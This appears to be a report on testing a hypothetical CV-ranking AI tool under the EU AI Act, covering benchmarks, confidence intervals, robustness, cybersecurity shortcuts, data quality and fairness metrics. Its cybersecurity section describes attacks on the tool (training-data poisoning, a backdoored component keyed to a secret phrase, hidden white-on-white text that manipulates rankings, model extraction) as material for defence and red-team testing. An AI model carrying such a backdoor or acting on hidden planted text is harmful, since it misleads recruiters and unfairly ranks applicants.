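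IMDA recommends testing an application's components as well as the whole system, because the application can give the right answer even after retrieving irrelevant documents.

Some benchmarks differ too much from the intended use. One fairness benchmark in COMPL-AI measures how much a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex. A language model could do well on it and still rank women lower when their CVs mention a career break. IMDA recommends public benchmarks for several risks but none for bias in decision-making, because the definition of fairness and the acceptable outcomes depend on the use. The choice of fairness metric for the CV-ranking tool therefore needs separate justification.

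Crosswalks often match the wording of requirements but not the duties they impose. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) groups seven ISO/IEC 42001 controls, including those on validation and event logs, in one block beside checks from eight AI Verify principles and a further group on organisational considerations. It does not show which checks correspond to which control or how completely they match. It is also out of date, because it refers to nine numbered items on fairness and the current framework has six fairness checks.

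A NIST crosswalk matches procedures for safely retiring AI systems with guidance on operation and monitoring in a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001. But a company could monitor its AI system every day without having a plan for retiring it, so evidence of monitoring alone would not show that the company has those procedures.

This kind of error can also lead to tests for duties that the Act does not impose. COMPL-AI derives a corrigibility requirement from Article 7, but that article lists what the Commission must consider when it changes the high-risk uses in Annex III. It does not require providers to build anything. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues includes a check, based on a UNESCO recommendation, for an independent ethics committee or officer, which the Act does not require.

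The CV-ranking company can avoid most of these errors by checking the legal text for every row it copies. It should record who owes the duty and what that person must do, then mark the match as full, partial or absent.

### The case for imperfect metrics

Published benchmarks have many faults, but each one applies the same faults to every product, and a provider cannot quietly change it after a bad result. If providers designed all their own tests, each could choose the test that suited its product. An employer choosing between three CV-ranking tools would then see three "robustness" figures that it could not compare, and an authority would have to study each method before it could judge the result.

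Buscemi and colleagues argue that regulators need comparable evidence to learn from experience with the Act. COMPL-AI's results partly support this argument. Its fairness benchmarks are crude, but all 12 models scored low on them, which suggested that fairness had been neglected. Separate tests by 12 companies might never have revealed this pattern. Public benchmarks also save work, and IMDA recommends them where they are well designed and represent the company's own context.

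These are good reasons to publish a common metric, but the metric still isn't evidence for a claim it doesn't measure. The CV-ranking company could use a shared benchmark to compare versions of its tool or to show customers how it compares with competitors, and rely on its own layout test for Article 15(4). Annex IV requires the company to explain why its performance metrics are appropriate for the tool, and the fact that everyone else uses a metric would be a weak explanation. But if the tool did much worse than its competitors on a common benchmark, the company should find out why before signing the declaration, even if the tool had passed all the company's own tests.

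## Testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Most of the CV-ranking company's test results count towards Article 15, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. Article 15(1) requires the tool to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently. Article 15(3) requires the company to declare the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 15(4) requires the tool to be resilient to errors. If the tool keeps learning after the sale, Article 15(4) also requires the company to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 15(5) requires the tool to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance.

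Engineers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15(4) as covering accidental disturbances and Article 15(5) as covering deliberate ones. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), another legal analysis, also uses "robustness" for a system's resistance to people who try to bypass its safeguards. The company should record which paragraph of Article 15 each test supports, because the Act offers easier ways to show compliance for cybersecurity, but not for accuracy or robustness.

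### What the 92% supports

The tool agreed with the recruiters' panel on 1,840 of 2,000 applications, or 92.0%. A different 2,000 applications would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect, and a common choice for percentages is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of applications, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 90.7% to 93.1%. If the company repeated the exercise many times, roughly 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate of agreement.

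The whole interval lies above the company's release threshold of 90%, so the test is good evidence that the tool meets it for applications like these. If the tool had been right on 184 of only 200 applications, the score would still be 92%, but the interval would run from 87.4% to 95.0%. Because that interval includes 90%, the company could not tell from the test whether the tool meets the threshold.

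The formula assumes that the company drew the applications independently. Suppose instead that they came from 20 vacancies with 100 applicants each. Results from the same vacancy tend to resemble each other, because the tool may be more accurate for some kinds of job than others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of applications per vacancy and ρ is the correlation between results within a vacancy. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 2,000 applications provide about as much information as 336 independent ones, and the interval widens to 88.6% to 94.4%, so the tool no longer clearly passes. An assessor should ask which vacancies the applications came from as well as how many applications there were.

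A single percentage also doesn't show how many errors of each kind the tool made. Suppose the panel chose 400 of the 2,000 applicants for interview, and the tool's 160 errors were 100 wrong rejections and 60 wrong recommendations. Its recall, the share of the panel's choices that it found, would be 75%. Its precision, the share of its recommendations that the panel agreed with, would be 83%. A useless tool that rejected everybody would still agree with the panel 80% of the time.

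Which error matters more depends on the use. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a video filter for children with software that detects shoplifters. The filter should have high precision in the videos it lets through, even if it blocks some harmless ones. A shop may prefer high recall and accept false alarms. Article 15(3) refers to "levels" and "metrics" in the plural, and the CV-ranking company would be wise to declare recall and precision alongside the 92%.

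### Small groups and tests without failures

The 2,000 applicants include 50 people over 60, and the tool is right about 41 of them, or 82%, with an interval of about 69% to 90%. It is right about 92.3% of everyone else, so it probably does worse for older applicants, but the gap could be as small as 2 points or as large as 23. Whether the gap is acceptable is a matter for the bias tests. Narrowing the interval to about three points either side would require about 630 applicants over 60. If the proportion of older applicants stays the same, a random sample would need more than 25,000 applications to include that many, so the company should deliberately select applications from older people for the test.

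Next, the engineers take 300 CVs and make one small change to each, such as a spelling mistake or a different date format. None of the recommendations change. With 95% confidence, the company can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a tool with a true rate of 1% would still pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). If the tool receives 100,000 such applications a year, a 1% failure rate would affect 1,000 people. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after n tests without a failure is 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests with no failures.

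These tests must be independent too. If the engineers had taken 30 CVs and changed each one in ten ways, they would have run 300 tests but learned much less about how the tool handles other people's CVs.

The company passed its layout test in June 2027, but that result looks less certain once sampling error is considered. Twelve of 1,000 applications (1.2%) changed label, against a limit of 2%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.7% to 2.1%, so the true rate could be just over the limit. A one-sided 95% bound, which estimates only how high the rate might be, is 1.9%, just under the limit. Both calculations are defensible, so the company should have stated in its test plan which one would decide the result, or that it would simply compare the observed rate with the limit.

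### When the applicants change

These figures describe applicants like those in the sample, where 2.5% of people are over 60. Suppose 30% of an employer's applicants are over 60. If the tool performs as before in each age group, its overall agreement falls to 0.7 × 92.3% + 0.3 × 82%, or 89.2%. This is below the company's threshold and outside the original interval, even though the software is the same and the statistics were correct.

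The 82% may also not hold for a different group of older applicants, for example if the 50 in the test were mostly office managers and the employer attracts retired people returning to work. The 1% limit on changed recommendations may not hold for an employer whose applicants photograph their CVs with a phone, because none of the 300 CVs was a photograph.

Sometimes the right answers change even though the CVs look the same. An employer may stop caring about degrees and start looking for experience with a particular program. Software that compares new CVs with old ones would miss this change, so the company would need recruiters to label some recent applications.

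Article 15(1) requires the tool to perform consistently throughout its life, but the Act does not define "consistently". Nolte and colleagues try to connect this term, among others, with machine-learning research. Before the sale, the company can at least sort its test results by date. If the tool agreed with the panel on 94% of applications from 2024, 92% from 2025 and 90% from 2026, the average would be 92%, but the tool could well be below 90% by the first sale in early 2028. The rest of the evidence has to come from monitoring after the sale.

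### Errors, faults and feedback loops

To test robustness, a company needs to decide what must stay stable and under which disturbances. Tamponi and colleagues call these the "robustness of what" and the "robustness to what". They show why the second matters with two studies of similar image classifiers that detect disease. In one, researchers tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis classifier on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and also tested it on American X-rays. Both studies measured how much performance fell, but a good result against attacks is little evidence that a classifier will work on images from a new source, or the reverse.

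For the CV-ranking tool, the company might require both the label and the rank to stay stable under layout changes, spelling mistakes and different file types. It also needs to test how the tool handles faults in the system itself. Buscemi and colleagues list methods for this, including stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases, and chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in conditions close to real use.

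For example, the engineers could upload 500 applications and shut down the file reader halfway through. If the tool gives the unread applicants the lowest score, the recruiter will not know that anything went wrong. Article 15(4) mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and a simple one here would be to put unread files in a separate list for a person to check. Another test could connect the tool to an employer's recruitment software that writes dates in the American order. The tool might then misread a job that lasted from January to December as a much shorter one.

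Feedback loops need a different kind of test because the damage builds up over time. Suppose the tool retrains itself on recruiters' decisions. Recruiters mostly read the applications at the top, so applicants near the bottom rarely get an interview, and the tool learns to rate similar applicants as unsuitable. Its agreement with recruiters could even rise while this happens. The company can simulate several rounds of retraining before the sale and check each version against the original panel's labels. It can also give recruiters a random selection of low-ranked applications and measure how many deserved an interview.

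The duty on feedback loops covers only systems that "continue to learn" after the sale. It is unclear whether this includes a system that a company retrains on recruiters' decisions and re-releases twice a year. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because each version is fixed once customers have it. But the same feedback loop exists, and the company would still have to address it under the Act's rules on risk and data.

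### Standards that supply methods

The standards set very few pass marks. The ISO/IEC documents mostly describe measurement methods, and the European drafts on accuracy and robustness are at an early stage.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Pass mark for a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring classification performance | Published in 2022 | None |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Measuring classification, regression, clustering and recommendation | In development in July 2026 | None expected |
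| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | Parts 1 and 2 published, Part 3 planned | None in Parts 1 and 2 |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Guidelines on testing AI-based systems | Published in 2020 | None |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development in July 2026 | None expected |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project begun in August 2026 | Not yet known |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 | Not yet known |
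| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry from May 2026 | Acceptance criteria for security tests |

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, gives the status of the two series and of ISO/IEC 4213. ISO/IEC 4213 will be more useful to the CV-ranking company than the existing specification, because it covers recommendation, which is closer to ranking than classification is.

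The 24029 series covers only neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern AI. Part 1 is a technical report that gives "background about existing methods" (iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* catalogue). According to Tamponi and colleagues, the report divides them into statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops; formal methods, which give mathematical proofs; and empirical methods, which rely on experiments and expert judgement. Part 2 explains how to select and apply formal methods (Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*).

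A formal proof can establish that no change within fixed limits will alter the result, which no number of tests can do. For an image, the limit might be a small change in the brightness of each pixel. A sensible limit is much harder to set for a CV, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The proof would also cover only the model, not the file reader.

JTC 21 has recently reorganised its drafts. The European Parliament's October 2026 note still lists accuracy and robustness under prEN 18229-2, but the Luxembourg data sheet now lists transparency under that number. The German standards body DIN lists accuracy as Part 4 on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as Part 5 on another page. Both projects began on 4 August 2026. The drafters can presumably reuse text from the old Part 2, but at the pace of EN 18286 they would have only about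 13 months to finish in time for citation.

The accuracy standard is unlikely to contain a number for recruitment tools, because it will not be specific to any sector (StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*). Tamponi and colleagues criticise this approach, noting that the Commission's standardisation request calls for domain-specific specifications where relevant and a range of technical options for providers to choose from. They propose general standards with more detailed ones for each domain, plus a repository of tests and benchmarks that standards bodies would update as providers report what worked.

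The repository would help engineers, but a recently added method could not provide a presumption of conformity, because the Commission would not yet have cited it. The proposal for domain standards is more promising, although JTC 21 has struggled to finish even the general standards.

### What makes a level appropriate

A score of 92% could be good for a tool that ranks CVs and far too low for one that matches blood donors with patients. Whether a score is "appropriate" depends on what the system is for and what happens when it is wrong, which the score does not measure. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a November 2026 checklist for recruitment systems that reflects this by leaving the answers to providers. For cybersecurity, for example, providers state which indicators they used, which thresholds they consider appropriate and how their measures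 affect the other requirements.

The company can first compare its result with the state of the art, which Article 8 requires it to take into account. If competing tools reach 96% on comparable applications, the company needs a good explanation for its 92%. It can also compare its tool with a simpler one, such as a basic keyword filter. If the filter agrees with the panel 91% of the time, the company should not present 92% as an achievement. These comparisons are valid only if the tools are tested on similar applications and labels, and competitors rarely publish enough detail to check this.

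The company can also compare the tool with current practice. Suppose a second panel of recruiters labels the same 2,000 applications and agrees with the first panel on 93%. The tool then agrees with the first panel almost as often as other recruiters do, and a score of 99% might only mean that it had learned the first panel's habits. This comparison is probably the company's best argument for accepting 92%.

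But matching recruiters is not enough if recruiters are bad at choosing. The company might also reasonably demand more of the tool than of a person, because a recruiter who dislikes unusual career paths affects one employer's vacancies, while a tool with the same fault can turn down an applicant with such a path at every employer that uses it.

The third consideration is severity of harm. Tamponi and colleagues argue for lower tolerance where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. Wrongly recommending an applicant wastes a few minutes of a recruiter's time, but an applicant wrongly placed near the bottom may lose a job and never find out why. The company should therefore set a stricter limit on wrongful rejections. In the example above, the tool misses a quarter of the people the panel would interview, so 92% agreement may well not be appropriate. Somebody at the company still has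 to choose an exact number and explain it, because severity alone does not determine one.

The levels also affect each other. Some changes that make a model more accurate also make it more vulnerable to attack. Tamponi and colleagues report this effect for batch normalisation, a common training technique. A version that agrees with the panel 91% of the time and handles layouts well could be a better choice than one that reaches 93% but often fails on two-column CVs. If the company makes this trade-off, it should record the results for both versions.

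### Why failed attacks do not prove security

Article 15(5) lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate. For the CV-ranking tool they could look like this:

- Data poisoning: somebody adds hundreds of fake applications to the training data so that the tool favours graduates of one college.
- Model poisoning: the company downloads a ready-made component that a stranger has altered to give top marks to any CV containing a secret phrase.
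- Adversarial examples, or model evasion: an applicant adds white text on a white background that the recruiter cannot see but the tool can read.
- Confidentiality attacks: somebody sends the tool many CVs and uses the scores to copy the model or work out whose data trained it.

The article also lists model flaws, which are weaknesses in the model that an attacker can exploit.

*Regulating AI Agents* interprets Article 15 as covering how a system behaves under interference, not theft of the model. This fits the opening sentence of Article 15(5), but it is too narrow for the list later in that paragraph, which includes confidentiality attacks. The draft cybersecurity standard counts model theft as a confidentiality attack. A stolen copy also makes other attacks easier, because an attacker can try thousands of altered CVs on it without anybody noticing.

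An applicant who hides text in a CV to manipulate the ranking is probably an "unauthorised third party", even though the employer invited the application, because an invitation to send a CV is not permission to manipulate the ranking. Even if an authority disagreed, the tool would have to cope with the hidden text under Article 15(4), which covers errors that arise from interaction with people.

Accuracy tests will miss most of these attacks. A tool with a secret phrase in its model could still score 92% on the 2,000 applications, because none contains the phrase.

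Suppose the company hires security testers, who try 300 attacks, and all of them fail. The company cannot conclude that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed. That calculation worked for spelling mistakes and date formats because the engineers could sample the changes that ordinary applicants make. Attacks cannot be sampled this way because an attacker keeps looking for one method that works, and can then post it online for thousands of applicants to copy. The share of successful attacks could rise from zero to nearly 100% within a day.

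The result also depends on the testers and on how much time and access they have. Ten days of testing with full access to the model is much more demanding than an afternoon of testing the login screen. Tamponi and colleagues cite research showing that a model can seem more robust than it is when testers use weak attacks. A successful attack, however, proves that a vulnerability exists, regardless of the tester.

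Nolte and colleagues explain why complete protection is impossible. The draft cybersecurity standard likewise "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", according to the opening pages of the enquiry draft reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. It aims for an appropriate level of resilience. A provider that cannot reasonably use a technique may use another if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation.

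The draft has clauses on acceptance criteria, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing (in which people act as attackers), and testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and confidentiality attacks. It covers only attacks specific to AI, so a provider that follows it still needs ordinary protection for its servers and passwords. iTeh Standards gives January 2027 as the expected publication date.

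The company can report that two experienced testers had the complete tool and its model for ten days, which methods they tried, what they found and how the engineers fixed it. This is a narrower claim than "the tool is secure". The company should add evidence on the other parts of Article 15(5), which requires measures to detect attacks, respond to them and limit the damage, as well as prevent them. To detect hidden text, the tool could compare the text it reads in a file with the text visible on the page, and alert the recruiter when they differ. This could work even when the wording of the hidden text is new.

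### Two legal shortcuts for cybersecurity

The first shortcut is in Article 42(2), under which a system with an EU cybersecurity certificate is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only those the certificate covers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 42*, a statement of conformity also counts. Either document must be issued under a Cybersecurity Act (Regulation (EU) 2019/881) scheme whose references have been published in the Official Journal.

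A certificate may not cover every relevant threat. The first EU scheme, EUCC, builds on Common Criteria, an international method of evaluating IT products. The developer writes a security target, which defines the threats and security functions for the evaluation. If the CV-ranking company's target covered stolen passwords and intercepted data but not poisoned training data, the certificate would give no presumption of conformity on poisoning.

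The second shortcut uses the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. The 2026 amendment added Article 42(3), under which a high-risk AI system is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 if it falls within the CRA and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. According to recital 19, the new paragraph is meant to make the existing rule more visible, so providers have not gained a new exemption.

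An authority could still show that a company did not meet the conditions for being "deemed" compliant, although the company might argue that "deemed" sounds stronger than "presumed" and so cannot be rebutted. There are three conditions. The product must fulfil the CRA's essential requirements, the manufacturer's processes must do so too, and the CRA declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

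This third condition largely settles whether the shortcut covers AI-specific attacks. The essential requirements in Annex I of the CRA are general, such as selling products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, controlling access and providing security updates, and do not name data poisoning or adversarial inputs. A company that read only that list could believe it had finished without testing the model. However, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment under the CRA should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A recital is not binding by itself, but this one supports the natural reading of Article 12(1), which is that the declaration must cover these attacks before it can replace separate proof under Article 15.

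The shortcut therefore saves the company from documenting the same security work twice, but the company still has to test the model. The shortcut also doesn't cover accuracy and robustness requirements, which the recital expressly leaves unaffected, so a CRA-compliant tool that misreads two-column CVs still has a problem under Article 15(4).

Standards for the CRA are only beginning to appear. The first came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The Commission also plans to issue guidelines, including some on how the two laws interact, according to a document on IPEX, the EU platform where parliaments exchange information.

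The CV-ranking company may not be able to use the CRA, which covers products with digital elements and the remote processing they depend on. A service that employers open in a web browser generally falls outside it. If the company also sold a program that recruiters install on their computers, the program and the cloud service behind it could fall within the CRA, whose main obligations start to apply on 11 December 2027. The company should find out whether the CRA applies before it plans its security tests, because without the CRA or a suitable certificate it has to prove the tool's cybersecurity directly under Article 15.

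## Testing for bias and data quality

In the accuracy test, the CV-ranking tool correctly assessed 82% of applicants over 60 and 92% of everyone else. Article 10 of the Act requires the company to check the data behind the tool for biases that could cause differences like this. The article is mostly about data, so comparing the tool's results for different groups meets only part of the requirement.

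### What Article 10 requires

The requirements cover training data (which the model learns from), validation data (which engineers use to adjust it), and test data (which they hold back to measure the finished version). If a system is not trained, for example because engineers wrote its rules by hand, the requirements apply only to the test data.

According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where customers will use the system.

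For recruitment tools, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* asks whether every attribute in the test data is directly relevant to job performance or the role. A list of hobbies usually isn't relevant. The company needs applicants' sex and age to check for bias, but it can keep them in a separate file that the tool never reads.

When engineers check data for completeness, they often check only whether each record has all its fields, but *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) points out that the Act also extends the term to coverage of populations. If the company sells the tool in Poland, a set of 2,000 CVs with no blank fields but no Polish applicants is complete only in the first sense.

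Suppose 30% of the people the tool will rank are in Poland, but only 5% of the test applications come from there. The 92% mostly describes results from other countries. The company can add 600 Polish applications, because Article 10(3) lets a combination of data sets meet the requirements. The same rule lets it add applications from people over 60, for whom it needs a larger sample. It should weight each group by its real share of applicants when calculating the overall figure. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) treats this kind of measurement as a partly normative choice. For instance, somebody has to decide whether the test should resemble the applicants of today's customers or those of customers the company hopes to win.

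Article 10(2) requires the company's data management to cover where the data came from, how people labelled them and what the company assumes they measure. For this tool, the main assumption is that a recruiter's "interview" label measures suitability for the job. The company must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against those it finds.

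AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, published non-binding guidance on this in December 2025. It gives the example of a tool for promoting employees that was trained on records of managers from 1900 to 2000. Nearly all of them were men, so the tool might recommend only men. The records are accurate, so a search for errors would not find the problem. AESIA concludes that a provider must always analyse bias, but whether it needs to correct an imbalance depends on the context. A provider that leaves an imbalance uncorrected should write down why, since Article 10(2)(g) requires measures against any bias likely to cause the harms listed above.

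### Standards for data quality and bias

None of these documents gave a presumption of conformity in October 2026, but several describe useful measurements.

| Document | Subject | What a tester can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Data quality measures | Measure accuracy, completeness, balance, diversity, relevance and representativeness of data |
| ISO/IEC 5259-1, -3, -4 and -5 | Concepts, management, processes and governance | Check how an organisation looks after its data |
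| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Bias in AI systems | Compare selection and error rates between groups |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treatment of unwanted bias | Test data and models against criteria set beforehand |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Measure representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Assess bias in data and models |

Balance and representativeness, two of the data quality characteristics that ISO/IEC (2025) lists in Part 2 of the 5259 series, can conflict. If 60% of applicants are men, a test set with 1,000 men and 1,000 women is balanced but not representative. Balance makes it easier to compare the groups, and representativeness makes the overall figure more realistic.

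The measures are also harder to use than they look. Most are ratios, such as the number of values with correct syntax divided by the number that should have it. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) found that the ISO standards leave open how to decide whether a value is correct. The paper sorts the measures by what a tester needs to apply them. A computer can count missing values with no further information. To check whether a graduation year is plausible, it needs limits, which an expert can set or software can learn from clean reference data. Some measures, such as how accessible the data are to a particular user, depend on human judgement, so software cannot calculate them.

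Jung and colleagues implemented 20 of the measures in an open-source library. When they deliberately added errors to data sets, the scores fell, and so did the performance of models that used the data. The CV-ranking company could use such a library to detect when a new batch of CVs has lower data quality than the last one. But if it uses past successful applicants as its "clean" reference, the software may treat an unusual career as an error.

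TR 24027 describes several bias metrics and sources of bias, such as labelling and unrepresentative samples (ISO/IEC, 2023). TS 12791 covers the treatment of bias in classification and regression, which predicts a number (ISO/IEC, 2024). Its title and scope do not include ranking, which matters for a tool whose main output is an ordered list.

The European drafts on datasets and bias may go further. Davenport (2025), convenor of the working group that writes them, outlined both in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The dataset draft had a section on the "semantic independence" of test data, presumably to stop companies from testing on reworded copies of their training data. The bias draft had a heading for measures of bias, marked "help welcomed".

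DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) describes the bias draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". If the final text relied on that phrase alone, a company could exclude a bias by not specifying that it was unwanted. Article 10 does not allow this, because it defines the relevant biases by their likely effects on people.

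### The presumption for data from the setting of use

Under Article 42(1), a tool trained and tested on data that reflect the setting of use is presumed to comply with Article 10(4). The presumption saves little work, because the provider must first show that its data reflect the setting, which is most of what Article 10(4) requires. The CV-ranking company would need to show which countries, languages, qualification systems and kinds of job its data cover. Because both the training and the test data must reflect the setting, a tool trained on German applications and tested on Polish ones does not qualify for the presumption in Poland, however good the test result.

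The presumption also does not cover Article 10(2) or 10(3). Data that matches the setting can still be biased, because employers there may have discriminated for years. Recital 67, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, warns that bias in historical data can perpetuate and amplify existing discrimination.

### Two fairness metrics, two answers

The company now compares the tool's results for men and women in the test set. All the numbers are invented. The tool still makes 160 errors, but here 80 are wrong rejections and 80 are wrong recommendations.

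| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 800 |
| Selected by the tool | 300 (25%) | 160 (20%) |
| Suitable, according to the panel | 300 (25%) | 160 (20%) |
| Suitable applicants whom the tool selected | 248 of 300 (82.7%) | 132 of 160 (82.5%) |
| Unsuitable applicants whom the tool selected | 52 of 900 (5.8%) | 28 of 640 (4.4%) |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates. The tool fails it, since women's rate is only 0.80 times men's. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the company divides the difference of 5 percentage points by its standard error:

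z = (0.25 − 0.20) / √(0.23 × 0.77 × (1/1,200 + 1/800)) ≈ 2.6

Here 0.23 is the overall selection rate. If the tool really selected men and women at the same rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about 1% of such samples.

Equality of opportunity requires the tool to find the same share of suitable people in each group. The tool does this almost perfectly, finding 82.7% in one group and 82.5% in the other. Equalized odds also requires it to wrongly select the same share of unsuitable people in each group. Those shares differ by 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

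The arithmetic is correct. A group's selection rate is the share of suitable people times the rate at which the tool selects them, plus the share of unsuitable people times the rate at which it wrongly selects them. The panel judged 25% of men and 20% of women suitable, so any tool that has the same error rates for both sexes and is better than guessing will select a larger share of men than women. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), which examines AI hiring tools, cites the result that a system cannot optimise all the common fairness metrics at once.

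To reach demographic parity without selecting fewer men, the tool would have to select 40 more women. The panel called only 28 of the unselected women suitable, so at least 12 of the 40 would be women it had rejected. Whether that makes the tool less fair depends on whether the panel was right about them.

Suppose a second panel reads the same CVs without names or other signs of sex. It agrees with the first panel about the men and about the 160 women, but finds another 40 women suitable. The tool had selected eight of those 40, so its total is now 140 of 200 suitable women, or 70%, against 82.7% of suitable men. The gap in equality of opportunity has grown from almost nothing to nearly 13 points, although the tool has not changed. A company that relies on this metric therefore needs evidence about its labels. A blind second panel is one way to get it, although CVs can reveal a person's sex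 in ways that are hard to remove, such as maternity leave.

The result also depends on the cut-off. If an employer reads only the top 100 applications, and 75 of them are from men, the recruiter sees 6.3% of the male applicants and 3.1% of the female applicants. The ratio is then 0.50, compared with 0.80 at the company's own cut-off. The company should test several plausible list lengths, because employers will set their own cut-offs.

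### What EU non-discrimination law asks

EU non-discrimination law, which long predates the Act, determines whether either gap is unlawful. In employment, it covers sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. An applicant would normally bring a claim against the employer, but Article 10 requires the provider to look for biases likely to lead to prohibited discrimination.

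Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A tool that subtracted points from someone for being a woman would be a clear case. Deman (2026) notes in a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, that most AI systems don't use protected characteristics as inputs but rely on proxies, which are seemingly neutral data that correlate strongly with those characteristics.

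Proxies more often may involve indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a criterion as objectively justified by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

Suppose the tool gives points for uninterrupted employment, and women in the sample have more career breaks. The employer's aim of finding reliable staff is legitimate. But when the engineers remove the feature, agreement with the panel falls only from 92.0% to 91.8%, and the ratio of selection rates rises from 0.80 to 0.91. After that test, it would be hard to argue that the feature was necessary. The provider should run such comparisons, since an employer usually can't remove a feature from somebody else's model.

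The company couldn't safely close the gap by giving women a lower cut-off. That would treat applicants differently because of their sex, and EU law allows positive action only within narrow limits.

EU law has no fixed number for how large a disadvantage must be. In the United States, federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb. A selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The CV-ranking tool selects 20% of women and 25% of men, a ratio of exactly 80%, so selecting one fewer woman would put it below the threshold. The result also depends on which rates the tester compares. The tool rejects 80% of women and 75% of men, a ratio of only 1.07, which makes the disparity look much smaller.

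The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), about a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. When the rule began, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of women's rate to men's of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not, on the face of it, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified, but added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period. A provider can't derive a threshold from the ruling, because the Court left the assessment to the national court and the facts were very different from a hiring decision.

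### The comparison group

A court also has to decide whom to compare. Suppose the 2,000 applications were for two kinds of vacancy:

| Vacancy | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Technical support | 240 of 800 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Communications | 60 of 400 (15%) | 100 of 600 (16.7%) |
| Total | 300 of 1,200 (25%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |

Within each kind of vacancy, women do at least as well as men. The overall gap arises because most women applied for communications jobs, where the tool selects fewer people. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which TR 24027 lists among the sources of data bias.

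Comparing applicants within each vacancy seems fairer, since people applying for different jobs are not obviously in a comparable situation. But if the tool selects fewer applicants for communications jobs because it undervalues their experience, this comparison hides an effect that a court might want to examine. The company should report both tables and find out why selection rates differ between vacancies.

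### Can a standard metric settle the question?

In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that automating non-discrimination in Europe may be impossible because the law, by design, provides no "static or homogenous framework" for testing AI systems and leaves judges to interpret the rules in context. On this view, a programmer who applies the same comparison group and the same permitted gap between groups to every case substitutes their own judgement for the court's.

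Wachter and colleagues propose a common statistical baseline, conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the accepted ones, within categories such as the type of job. In the example, women are 42% of all rejected applicants and 35% of all accepted ones, which suggests a disadvantage. The disadvantage disappears when applicants are grouped by job type. Women are 20% of both the rejected and the accepted applicants for technical support, and 60% of the rejected and 63% of the accepted for communications. The measure gives a court consistent evidence, but somebody still has to justify the categories.

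*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) adds that lawyers and engineers often leave their normative assumptions unstated. Equality of opportunity, for example, assumes that the labels are fair, which the blind second panel called into question.

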